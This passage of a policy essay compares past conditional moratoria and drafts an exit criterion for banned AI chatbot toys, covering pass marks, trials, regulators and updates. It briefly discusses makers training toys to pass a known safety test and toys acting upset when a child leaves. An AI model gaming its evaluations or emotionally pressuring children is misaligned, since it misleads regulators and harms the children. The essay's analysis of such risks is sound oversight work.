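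Only one company, Nicolet Minerals, seriously tried to meet the moratorium's conditions. It wanted to mine zinc, copper and lead near Crandon, and in early 1999 it nominated three mines as examples, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Status Report on the Review of the Crandon Mine* (1999). It offered a California gold mine as the operating example, a gold mine in northern Canada as the closed example, and Sacaton, an Arizona copper mine that closed in 1984, as an example of both.

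DNR staff visited all three mines and met the local regulators. The staff would make a recommendation, and an administrative law judge would decide. In May 2002 the department told the company by letter that Sacaton did not qualify, according to the Wisconsin DNR's *1997 Act 171*. Its reviewers had no reason to believe the mine had polluted anything, but "there is simply not enough information from which to draw any conclusion" about the years after it closed. In 2003 the Chippewa and Potawatomi tribes bought the Crandon site, and the application ended without a final ruling on the condition.

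Some supporters of the law had meanwhile tried to make it stricter. In 1999 they petitioned the state's Natural Resources Board to require a single mine that met both ten-year tests, in an environment like Wisconsin's. Many who spoke for the petition said that the law did not achieve its goal. The board unanimously refused, because its job was to apply the legislature's wording. Writing the condition into law in 1998 had made it harder to change.

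Any company with a new method faced a long wait. A mine that opened on the day the law took effect, ran for ten years and then closed could not have met both tests by itself until May 2018. Before then, in December 2017, Governor Scott Walker signed a repeal of the condition, which he had voted for as a legislator in 1998. The repeal took effect the following July. Walker argued that improved technology had made pollution less likely, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017), but the DNR had never ruled that any applicant met the condition. The same act replaced a permanent trust fund for repairing mine damage with guarantees lasting at most 250 years after a waste site closes, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Nonferrous Metallic Mining*.

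The repeal did not lead to many new mines. In November 2026, one company was still preparing to drill another 25 exploratory holes in a national forest (Kaeding, 2026, *Mining company close to securing a prospecting permit*). An attempt to get permits for the Crandon deposit had failed in the 1980s, before the moratorium existed (Wisconsin DNR, *Recent and Potential Metallic Mining Projects in Wisconsin*). The condition was therefore probably not the only thing keeping mines out of Wisconsin.

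### Silicone breast implants

The FDA's restriction on silicone breast implants is the closest example of a moratorium that was lifted because of evidence of safety. In 1992 the agency found that none of the manufacturers' applications for premarket approval contained enough data. Its advisers had also seen reports of autoimmune disease in women with implants and evidence that some early models leaked excessively.

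From April 1992, according to an FDA timeline, women could get the implants only in controlled clinical studies, and only to rebuild a breast after cancer surgery, correct a deformity present from birth, or replace a ruptured implant. The women who stood to gain most could still get the product, and their doctors collected information about it. The agency refused approval for enlarging healthy breasts, but women who wanted this could choose saline implants, which stayed on the market. California's toy ban makes no exception for studies.

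The condition required makers to supply sufficient evidence of safety and effectiveness but set no maximum rupture rate, so they had to work out from the FDA's responses how much evidence would be enough. In 1999, a large review by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, found no convincing evidence that implants caused cancer or autoimmune disease, but it did find that ruptures and other problems in the breast itself were common. RAPS's *US Regulators Approve Fourth Breast Implant Product* summarizes the review less precisely, as finding the devices safe.

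Answering the best-known fear was not enough for approval. In 2003 a panel of advisers narrowly supported one maker's application, but the FDA turned it down and asked for more data. A second panel met in 2005. On November 17, 2006, after more than 14 years of restriction, the agency approved implants from Allergan and Mentor for breast reconstruction at any age and for enlargement from the age of 22.

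As a condition of the approvals, the FDA required the makers to follow more than 40,000 patients for ten years to look for rare harms, according to its *Update on the Safety of Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implants* (2011). The makers also had to study why implants failed and check how doctors informed patients. If none of 40,000 patients suffered a particular injury, its rate would probably be below one in 13,000, by the rule of three. But patients can drop out, and a maker has less reason to collect the missing data once its product is on sale. By 2011 Mentor had three-year data on only about a fifth of the patients in its large study. If only 8,000 of 40,000 patients remain and none has the injury, the study rules out only rates above about one in 2,700.

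### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops after October 1998, without ever passing a law to pause approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Seven other governments declared that they would not approve any GM product until someone showed that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment.

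No seed company could meet either condition. Only EU legislators could write the labeling rules, and the other condition required companies to show no adverse effect at all, a zero-tolerance standard like the strictest reading of AB 1064. Companies could still run field trials with a national government's permission, and the EU's scientific committees kept reviewing applications. Some crops received favorable scientific opinions but still waited for a decision. More evidence would not have helped them, because the decision depended on political agreement.

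The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The panel did not rule on the safety of GM crops, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale. But it held that waiting for better laws or more science did not by itself justify the delay. A government with too little evidence still had to reach a decision, though it could refuse an application or attach conditions to an approval.

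The pause had ended by the time of the ruling. The new labeling and tracing rules took full effect in April 2004, and in May the European Commission approved a type of GM sweet corn for import as food, after national ministers failed to agree. In one sense the pause ended because its condition was met, since the five governments had got the rules they asked for. But the labels only identified GM food and didn't show whether it was safe, and several governments kept opposing approvals. The EU did not approve another GM crop for planting until 2010, and since 2015 its members have been able to ban planting for reasons other than safety, such as land use.

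### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The Garante objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training its models on it, and did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people.

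On April 11 the authority published the measures it wanted, most of them by April 30. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data
- base its use of data for training on consent or legitimate interest, not on a contract with users
- let people object to that use, whether or not they had an account
- correct false statements about people on request, or erase them if correction was technically impossible
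- ask users' ages before letting them back in, and follow this later with a proper system of age verification

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, after OpenAI had added the notice, a form for objections and a question about users' age. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements and offered to erase them instead. The Garante lifted the suspension but continued its investigation.

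The Garante's conditions were specific. OpenAI could meet all those due in April, and an official could check them in an afternoon. Meeting them was much easier than showing that ChatGPT's answers were safe. The conditions concerned privacy, notice and age checks, and a child could pass the first age check by lying about a birthday. Where they addressed what ChatGPT said, the Garante accepted a remedy after the fact. If it had required that ChatGPT never make a false statement about anyone, the service would not have returned in four weeks. A similar order against the plush bear might produce a clear privacy notice within a month without stopping the bear from explaining how to light matches.

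### Comparing the five

| Stop | Condition for ending it | Who judged | Who could meet it | Study during the stop | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, California | A demonstrated, federally approved means of permanent waste disposal | Energy Commission, with a legislative veto | The federal government | Research and applications, but no construction | 50 years so far; still in force |
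| Sulfide mines, Wisconsin | One mine that had operated, and one that had been closed, for ten years without pollution | An administrative law judge, advised by the DNR | An applicant, if such mines existed | At mines elsewhere in the US and Canada | 20 years; repealed |
| Silicone breast implants, US | Sufficient evidence of safety and effectiveness | FDA | The makers | Yes, in clinical studies | 14 years; approved on trial data |
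| GM crops, EU | Labeling and tracing rules, or proof of no adverse effect | National governments and the European Commission | EU legislators for the rules; nobody for the proof | Field trials, with national permission | About five and a half years; approvals resumed after new rules |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Listed measures on privacy, notice and age checks | Data protection authority | OpenAI | Use continued outside Italy | Four weeks; lifted after OpenAI took the measures due |

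Two of the five stops, the implant restriction and the order against ChatGPT, ended because companies supplied what the regulator had asked for. In each case the companies could do the work themselves, and a single agency had the authority to accept it. The nuclear and GM crop conditions depended on governments, and no company ended either stop by producing better evidence. These cases support this part of the hypothesis.

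The specificity of the condition explains the outcomes less well. Wisconsin's condition was more exact than the FDA's, with two ten-year periods and a legal definition of pollution, yet legislators repealed it. The FDA published no pass mark, but it still lifted its restriction on the basis of evidence. A clear pass mark might have shortened the makers' 14-year wait, but the comparison with Italy can't show this, because adding a web form is quicker than following patients after surgery.

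Permission to study mattered most for implants, because the makers needed data from women who had them. In Wisconsin, companies could use evidence from mines in other states, but they couldn't go back and take missing measurements at a mine that closed in 1984.

Wisconsin is also the easiest case for a supporter of the hypothesis to explain away. The supporter could say that the condition was outside the applicant's power, because no company can change another mine's history, but a critic could answer that the company was free to nominate any mine in two countries. If deciding which reading is right depends on knowing the outcome, no case could ever count against the hypothesis.

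Five chosen cases cannot prove the hypothesis. Someone who picked two of the five at random would name the two that ended on evidence one time in ten, and the hypothesis was easier to fit to the cases because the outcomes were already known. Other factors could also explain the outcomes. Implants and ChatGPT both had many customers who wanted them back and regulators who could lift the moratorium without a vote. A fairer test would collect every conditional moratorium of the past fifty years and have researchers score the conditions without knowing how each moratorium ended.

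### When nobody meets the condition

Defenders of the California and Wisconsin moratoria argue that a moratorium hasn't failed just because nobody has met its condition. The Sierra Club and Wisconsin Resources Protection Council's *A Briefing Paper on Why Wisconsin's Mining Moratorium Law Should Be Preserved* argued that legislators should not repeal a safeguard "simply because the mining industry can't or won't meet the law". If every known sulfide mine pollutes, a rule against polluting mines should stop them all. In California, the environmental group Committee to Bridge the Gap makes a similar case in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*. Its director, Haakon Williams, says the country is no closer to a responsible solution for used nuclear fuel than it was fifty years ago, so the reason for the moratorium still holds.

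Defenders of the Wisconsin law describe it in different ways. The Sierra Club and its partner called it a moratorium "in name only", since any company could apply and try to meet its conditions. Clean Wisconsin's *Passed Mining Moratorium Act* lists it among the group's victories because it "essentially put an end to" many types of metal mining in the state. That description supports opponents' claim that the law was a de facto ban. Even so, the ban was justified if the mines it kept out would have done more harm than good.

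It is hard to tell from the record whether they would have. Norton (2017) argued in *Wisconsin and the Dangers of Sulfide-ore Copper Mining* that legislators, by repealing the law, tacitly confirmed that all such mines pollute. That doesn't follow, because legislators could also have thought that the search for an example was too slow or that the condition was a poor test of a new mine.

Wisconsin's Flambeau copper mine, which ran for four years and closed in 1997, shows that it can be unclear whether a mine has polluted, even when regulators know the mine well. The Sierra Club and its partner cite a federal judge's 2012 ruling that the mine's owner had violated the Clean Water Act. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2013, so it could no longer count as a legal finding of pollution under the moratorium. By 2014, however, state and federal regulators had listed a nearby stream as impaired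 by copper and zinc.

The defenders' case would be strongest if the DNR had found that the nominated mines polluted, but at Sacaton it found too little data to tell. Because the applicant had the burden of proof, the DNR had to treat an unmonitored mine the same as a polluting one. That is a reasonable way to decide on a permit, but it left Wisconsin's legislators in 2017 without a finding on whether a clean sulfide mine was possible.

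## What a workable exit criterion would contain

Unlike Wisconsin's mining condition, an exit criterion for talking toys should teach legislators something even if every toy fails.

Supporters of the moratoria have not yet defined a workable exit criterion. In a California State Senate press release, State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, called for a halt to AI toys "until they are proven safe for kids". He then said the pause would last until manufacturers had worked out the dangers, but he named no test for either condition.

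A criterion that an official could apply must specify nine things: the product it covers, the harms that count, the threshold, the accepted evidence, the judge, the judge's deadline, the consequence of missing it, the treatment of updates, and the grounds for withdrawing approval.

### The product, the harms and the pass mark

Test results can support approval only for one toy running one version of a language model, for children of stated ages, since Kumma's answers changed when its owner switched models. If approval covered every chatbot toy at once, one safe toy would clear unsafe ones for sale. To save work, a regulator could let toys with identical software share their conversation tests and require separate tests only for physical parts, such as seams and eyes.

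The North Carolina General Assembly's Senate Bill 963, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), would set the scope of licensing by subject, requiring a license for any chatbot that "deals substantially with health information". A 2025 bill with the same test was still in committee in March 2026, according to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). The article also reports that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million users asks a health question each week, so a general chatbot might need a license because of what people ask it. Age limits on toys raise a similar problem. Three-year-olds will also play with a toy bear meant for their siblings aged 5 to 8, so its maker should test it with younger children even if the approval doesn't cover them.

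If the list of harms is closed, the maker knows what to test for, but the regulator has to approve a bear that harms children in a way nobody listed. An open list lets the regulator refuse that bear, even for a reason the maker could not have foreseen. A sensible law would use a closed list for approval and an open one for withdrawal. Researchers have already drafted some lists. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes KIDBench, a set of test questions that covers ten categories of danger for children aged 7 to 11.

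For some harmful features, an exit criterion doesn't need to set an acceptable failure rate. Hughes reports that some toys in PIRG's latest tests acted upset when a child had to leave. A regulator could ban this behavior, and a tester could check for it by saying goodbye to the toy a few hundred times.

China has had a numerical pass mark for open-ended chatbots since November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, puts the sample at 1,000 questions. This pass mark would be far too lenient for everyday conversations with the plush bear, because it would allow 110 million failures out of 1.1 billion. A score of 90% may be respectable if testers use questions designed to provoke bad replies,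 but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get one. The bear needs a limit on severe failures per child per year in ordinary use.

The criterion must also specify which evidence is required before approval. North Carolina's bill would require license holders to show that their chatbots work through peer-reviewed controlled trials "with real-world performance data", and to compare them with human experts. For a toy, the comparison might be with a babysitter. The bill doesn't make clear whether a company must finish the trials before it gets a license. If it must, the company would need real-world data from a product it could not yet legally operate in the state. It would also have to wait for peer review, which has no fixed deadline.

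### The judge, the deadline and the default

The same bill would have North Carolina's Department of Justice judge applications. The department would consider "industry standards" and endorsements from qualified experts, though a company could probably find some experts to endorse its product. The licensing part of the bill sets aside $50,000 to publicize the rules but nothing for reviewing applications, though companies would pay fees.

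Officials who judge an industry can come to serve it, which economists call *regulatory capture*. More than twenty companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the Chinese standard. They understand the technology better than most officials do, but they had a reason to prefer a pass mark their own models could meet. Auditors can have a similar conflict of interest. Under North Carolina's bill, each license holder would arrange its own annual audit, so an auditor who wanted next year's contract would have a reason to be lenient. A toy maker should instead pay the regulator, which would choose the laboratory.

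Hughes reports that Governor Hochul plans to propose putting independent experts inside companies that build the most advanced AI. A toy company has little need for an on-site expert as long as the regulator can read its raw transcripts.

A judge can also be too cautious. An official may lose their job if a bear they approved teaches a child to light a fire, but nobody will find out if they refuse a safe one. The criterion therefore needs a deadline, which North Carolina's bill lacks. Six months would be reasonable for the bear, since a computer could run even 520 million simulated conversations in about five weeks at the speed assumed earlier.

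The law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic approval would reward a maker for overwhelming a small office with documents, while automatic refusal would let the office extend the ban by doing nothing. A compromise is to let the maker sell a limited number of bears until the regulator decides, which would put some pressure on the regulator without exposing a million children.

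### Updates and withdrawal

The Chinese standard suggests retesting a model after every optimization, update or upgrade. For the bear, a change control plan like the FDA's could require the full test only for a new language model or filter. If the supplier retires the approved model before its replacement passes, the bears can use scripted lines until it does.

A maker should lose its approval if it submitted false data, if its bear causes a new kind of serious harm, or if the bear fails too often. The limit on failures is hard to set because the number varies by chance from year to year. Suppose the limit is an average of ten severe failures a year among a million bears. If the regulator withdrew approval at the eleventh failure, a maker whose bears averaged exactly ten would lose its approval in about 42% of years. Waiting for the sixteenth would reduce that to 5%, but a maker whose bears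 averaged twenty would then have a 16% chance of keeping its approval through a given year.

These figures are valid only if somebody notices every failure. New York's October law on chatbot features for minors creates a public website for complaints, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). A similar site for toys could reveal failures that the maker's grader missed, though officials would have to check each complaint against a recording.

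Withdrawal should also apply to the bears already in homes, which the maker could switch to scripted lines. A child who has talked to a bear every night for a year may be upset by the change, so the maker should give parents a few days' warning unless the danger is immediate.

### The evidence trap

A toy can meet this criterion only if somebody can study it, and Hinduja argues that a sales ban prevents the most important studies. Legislators banned the toys partly because nobody knows what they do to children over several years. Researchers need to study children who live with the toys to find out, but the ban keeps the toys out of homes. California's legislators would therefore know about as little in 2031 as they do now, and would have the same reason to renew the ban.

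Hinduja also argues that bans punish careful companies. One toy might show parents every transcript, delete it after 90 days and have working parental controls, while another has none of these. SB 867 bans both, so neither maker has a reason to spend money on safety. This is a good argument for adding an exit criterion to the moratorium. If a careful maker could return to the market three years before its competitors, it would have a strong reason to pay for tests.

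Hinduja's other example is Kumma, which its maker repaired within weeks of PIRG's report, without any ban. But Alilo's bunny failed again after a similar scandal. Both cases also involved acute harms, which testers found by talking to the toys for an hour or less, whereas the evidence trap is about slow harms.

Keeping the toys on sale doesn't by itself produce evidence about slow harms. Talking toys were on sale throughout 2025 and most of 2026, but the main studies from that period of children using them involved 14, eight and 76 children. Hinduja concedes that researchers have very little data. Makers have little reason to pay for more while their toys are selling well. By contrast, when the FDA restricted silicone implants, makers paid for clinical studies because they had no other way back to the full market.

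Researchers can also study the toys wherever they remain legal. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. They may not stay on sale, because 52 members of Parliament have asked the business secretary to use his existing powers to remove them, as Mortimer later reported. If every government bans the toys while it waits for evidence from elsewhere, this source of evidence will disappear.

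Comparing states where talking toys are legal with states where they aren't won't help much. Suppose one child in 20 owns a toy where they are legal, and the toy reduces the time its owner spends with other people by ten minutes a day. The average across all children would fall by only half a minute. If that time typically varies by an hour from child to child, researchers would need about 180,000 children in each state to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could compare owners with other children instead, but parents may buy these toys because their children are lonely.

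### Studies the two laws would allow

The best evidence would come from lending talking bears to randomly chosen families. SB 867 and S.9408A forbid manufacture as well as sale, so researchers may not be allowed to do this even with bears that nobody sells.

A university in California could probably buy chatbot bears in another state and lend them to families. In the text reproduced by GovBuddy, SB 867 forbids making, selling or exchanging a chatbot toy, possessing one with intent to sell or exchange it, and offering one to a retailer. It doesn't forbid owning a toy or lending one free of charge. The university's legal position would be weaker if it built its own bears, because putting a chatbot into a plush bear in a California laboratory looks like manufacture.

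The law also exempts bots used only for "internal research", but researchers shouldn't rely on that. A court might decide that a child who talks to a bear at bedtime is playing with it, even if the conversation is part of a study. A maker that sold bears with the same chatbot in Nevada would have trouble claiming to use it only for research.

New York's act is stricter. The New York State Senate text also forbids distributing chatbot toys, which could include lending them, and it has no research exemption. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue a university over a careful study, but the university's lawyers might want written assurance of that. The bill's first version ordered a study of the toys but had no exemption either, so officials would have had to study toys that nobody could legally give to the children.

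Researchers in New York could probably avoid the ban by studying a version of the bear that has no memory. The toy act takes its definition of an "AI companion" from the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), a section of state law. Under that definition, a companion must simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. But memory is one of the features most likely to make a child dependent, so a study without it would leave out what researchers most need to examine.

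One useful study would need no exemption in either state, because families are allowed to keep the toys they already own. Researchers could recruit several hundred of these families and ask a random half to turn off the bear's conversation for six months. If children in that half began to spend more time with friends, the bear had probably been taking up some of that time. The study would miss children who had already lost interest in the toy, and any harm that lasted after the conversations stopped.

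Legislators could remove most of the legal doubt with one sentence: "This section does not apply to toys lent free of charge in a registered study that an independent ethics board has approved." They could also create a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a regulator lets a company sell a product to a limited number of customers under supervision. North Carolina's bill includes a limited version of this, since it would let the department exempt companies from some prohibitions when doing so is consistent with protecting the public. A sandbox lets the maker earn revenue and collect conversations from real homes. But its customers have chosen the toy, so it's a poor way to measure harms that develop slowly unless the regulator also requires a randomly chosen comparison group.

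### Trials with young children

Selling the bears without a trial tests them on children, with no comparison group and nobody obliged to record the results. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California, which supported SB 867, wrote that children "should not be the testing ground" for unregulated AI companions, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A trial would also give children a toy banned as too dangerous for them, which may seem contradictory, but it would include a comparison group and require someone to record the results.

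A trial can be much safer than ordinary sale because people can read every conversation, which nobody could do for a million bears. Suppose researchers want to show, at 95% confidence, that the bear takes less than ten minutes a day from a child's time with other people. If that time varies by an hour from child to child and the bear has no real effect, they need about 450 children in each group to have an 80% chance of showing it. Allowing for three families in ten to drop out, they should start with about 1,300 families, half with talking bears and half with identical silent ones. The 650 talking bears would have about 2,000 conversations a day, which four people could read in a working day.

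Ethics boards in the United States generally approve research that offers children no direct benefit only if it adds little risk to their everyday lives. The bear should therefore pass its tests for acute harms before the trial starts, and the researchers should agree in advance on what would make them stop. Parents must consent, and a child who doesn't want the bear should be free to give it back. Families also need to know that staff will read what their child says at bedtime and may have to report signs of abuse. When the trial ends, children could keep a bear that speaks only scripted lines, since taking the bear away could cause the distress the trial is meant to measure.

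Changes in how much time a child spends with other people, or distress when a parent puts the bear away, should become visible within months. Effects on language and friendships may take a year or two. Effects on how the children form relationships as teenagers will take about a decade. A child who is five in January 2027 will be nine when California's ban lapses and fifteen in 2037. A criterion that required results on teenagers would in effect ban the bear until at least the late 2030s. The regulator could instead approve the bear on one-year results and require the maker to keep following the children. Mentor's poor follow-up of its implant patients suggests that the maker should lose its approval if it lets too many families drop out.

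Simulation may help find slow-developing harms sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) proposes testing models with simulated children of different ages, because small studies with real children can't cover every model. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 432 relationships between users aged 3 to 29 and chatbots based on six models. Each relationship lasted 30 simulated days, and each day received a safety score from 0 to 4. The researchers concluded that short tests overestimate safety and that a stable estimate needs about 20 simulated days, or 140 turns of conversation.

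Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Depending on the model, 44% to 63% of relationships had a lower average score on day 30 than on day 1, but about half would if scores merely fluctuated from day to day. A more useful result for toy makers is that two of the models did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because obvious distress triggers stronger guardrails. A trial of the bear should therefore include children who are only a little lonely. Simulated children can help researchers decide what to look for, but they can't show whether the bear damages real children's friendships.

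### Five ways to end a moratorium

A toy could be allowed back on sale in five ways: product approval, a set date (which California and New York chose), a study, a standard written by an agency, or a narrower product.

| Exit by | Who gains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Legislators who disagree about what "safe" means; companies that can afford to wait | The toys return, or the ban continues, whatever they do to children |
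| Study | Researchers, and legislators who want to know more before voting | The results are late or unclear, or nobody acts on them |
| Rule-making | Makers who help write the standard, and later ones who get a known target | The agency never finishes, or makers write a test they can already pass |
| Product approval | Careful makers with money | Makers train their toys to pass the test, or a timid judge approves nothing |
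| Narrowing the product | Makers of scripted toys, and parents who want a predictable one | Makers remove the feature named in the law and keep the danger |

New York's toy act shows how narrowing can fail. A maker could probably sell the bear after removing its memory, even if it still explained how to light matches. Narrowing works much better if the bear can speak only lines that people have already read.

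New York could also have had an agency set the test through rule-making. The State Senate bill on unsafe chatbot features has a section on rule-making, while the toy act allows only the rules needed to carry out the ban. An agency can revise a test faster than a legislature can, but large companies can afford to send experts to every hearing, and parents usually can't.

Product approval gives makers their strongest reason both to collect evidence and to train for the test. KIDBench used its automated judge's feedback to improve replies to children's questions, then trained models on the results. That is a sensible way to build a safer model, but it means the regulator should keep its grader secret as well as its questions. The regulator could also give each toy a public test and a hidden one, since a much better score on the public test would suggest the maker had trained for it.

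The best arrangement combines several of these exits. An agency would write the test, each maker would apply for approval, and scripted toys would need no approval for what they say. The law should require approval for the other toys even after the ban lapses, because no maker will spend millions in 2030 to return a few months early if every toy can return in January 2031 anyway. If the agency hasn't written a test by then, legislators would have to renew the ban openly or let the toys back on the market.

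### A specimen for the plush bear

A criterion for the bear could fit on one page:

1. This approval covers one model of bear, running one version of its software, for children aged 5 to 8 at home.
2. A severe failure is a reply that could lead to serious injury or sexual harm.
3. The regulator's laboratory holds 520 million simulated conversations with the bear. The bear passes if it has at most one severe failure.
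4. In a one-year randomized trial with 1,300 families, the maker must show at 95% confidence that the bear takes less than ten minutes a day from children's time with other people.
5. The regulator decides within 180 days. If it is late, the maker may sell 10,000 bears until it decides.
6. After approval, the maker may sell 10,000 bears in the first six months, 90,000 in the next six, and any number after that.
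7. A new language model or filter must pass clause 3. Other updates go to 50 bears first.
8. The regulator suspends approval after one severe failure in the first six months, three in the next six, or sixteen in a later year among a million bears. It also does so for false data or a new kind of serious harm.
9. The maker follows the trial's families for ten years.

The test in clause 3 uses the earlier limit, an average of ten severe failures a year among a million bears. It allows one failure, so it needs more conversations than the 330 million required when none is allowed. Clause 6 widens sales in steps, like Utah's prescribing pilot. Each number in clause 8 is set so that a bear exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of reaching it.

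### Too weak and too costly

A child-safety advocate would object first that the criterion allows ten severe failures a year without requiring the bear to benefit children. The regulator could require the trial to show some benefit, such as a larger vocabulary, but the advocate could still ask why the maker doesn't sell a bear with scripted lines instead.

The advocate's best objection is to the average in clause 4. If one child in ten spent an hour less each day with other people and the rest were unaffected, the average loss would be six minutes, and the bear could pass. The children who lost the hour might well be the loneliest. A separate limit for lonely children would fix this, but if they are one child in ten, a trial that recruited families at random would have to be ten times as large. Researchers could instead recruit more lonely children, but they would have to justify to an ethics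 board testing the bear on the children most at risk.

Clause 7 also has a gap. The trial measures how children respond to one language model, but the maker can replace that model after repeating only the test for severe failures. Children might find the new model more charming and harder to stop using.

The manufacturer would first object to the cost. At one cent per conversation, the test in clause 3 would cost $5.2 million, and a trial at $2,000 per family would add $2.6 million. The manufacturer would spend this $7.8 million before selling any bears and could then sell only 100,000 in the first year, so the evidence would cost $78 per bear, compared with Kumma's retail price of $99. Meanwhile, a competitor could offer the same character in a tablet app without meeting any of these conditions.

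The test would also reject many good bears. A bear with five severe failures a year, half the limit, would fail clause 3 about two times in three. The maker could ask for a longer test, with 2.1 billion conversations and up to twelve failures allowed. The same bear would pass that test about 80% of the time, but it would cost $21 million.

The schedule would be hard for the manufacturer too. The trial takes a year, the decision up to six months and the limited sales another year, so unlimited sales might not begin until two and a half years after the trial started. By then the supplier might well have retired the language model, and the manufacturer would have to pay again for what clause 3 requires.

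The makers could jointly pay for one large trial of several bears, which would cost each of them less and include enough lonely children to study separately. The trial's 650 talking bears would also record about 710,000 real conversations in a year, which the laboratory could use to make its simulated children more realistic. For this, the trial would have to run after a smaller test for acute harms and before the full test in clause 3, with staff reading every transcript. If cheaper computing brings the cost of a test conversation down to a tenth of a cent, the full test will cost about $520,000 and the longer one only $2.1 million.

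The advocate and the manufacturer would still disagree about the ten failures. A better test wouldn't settle that, but a legislator can at least put the number in the bill so that both can argue about it before the vote.
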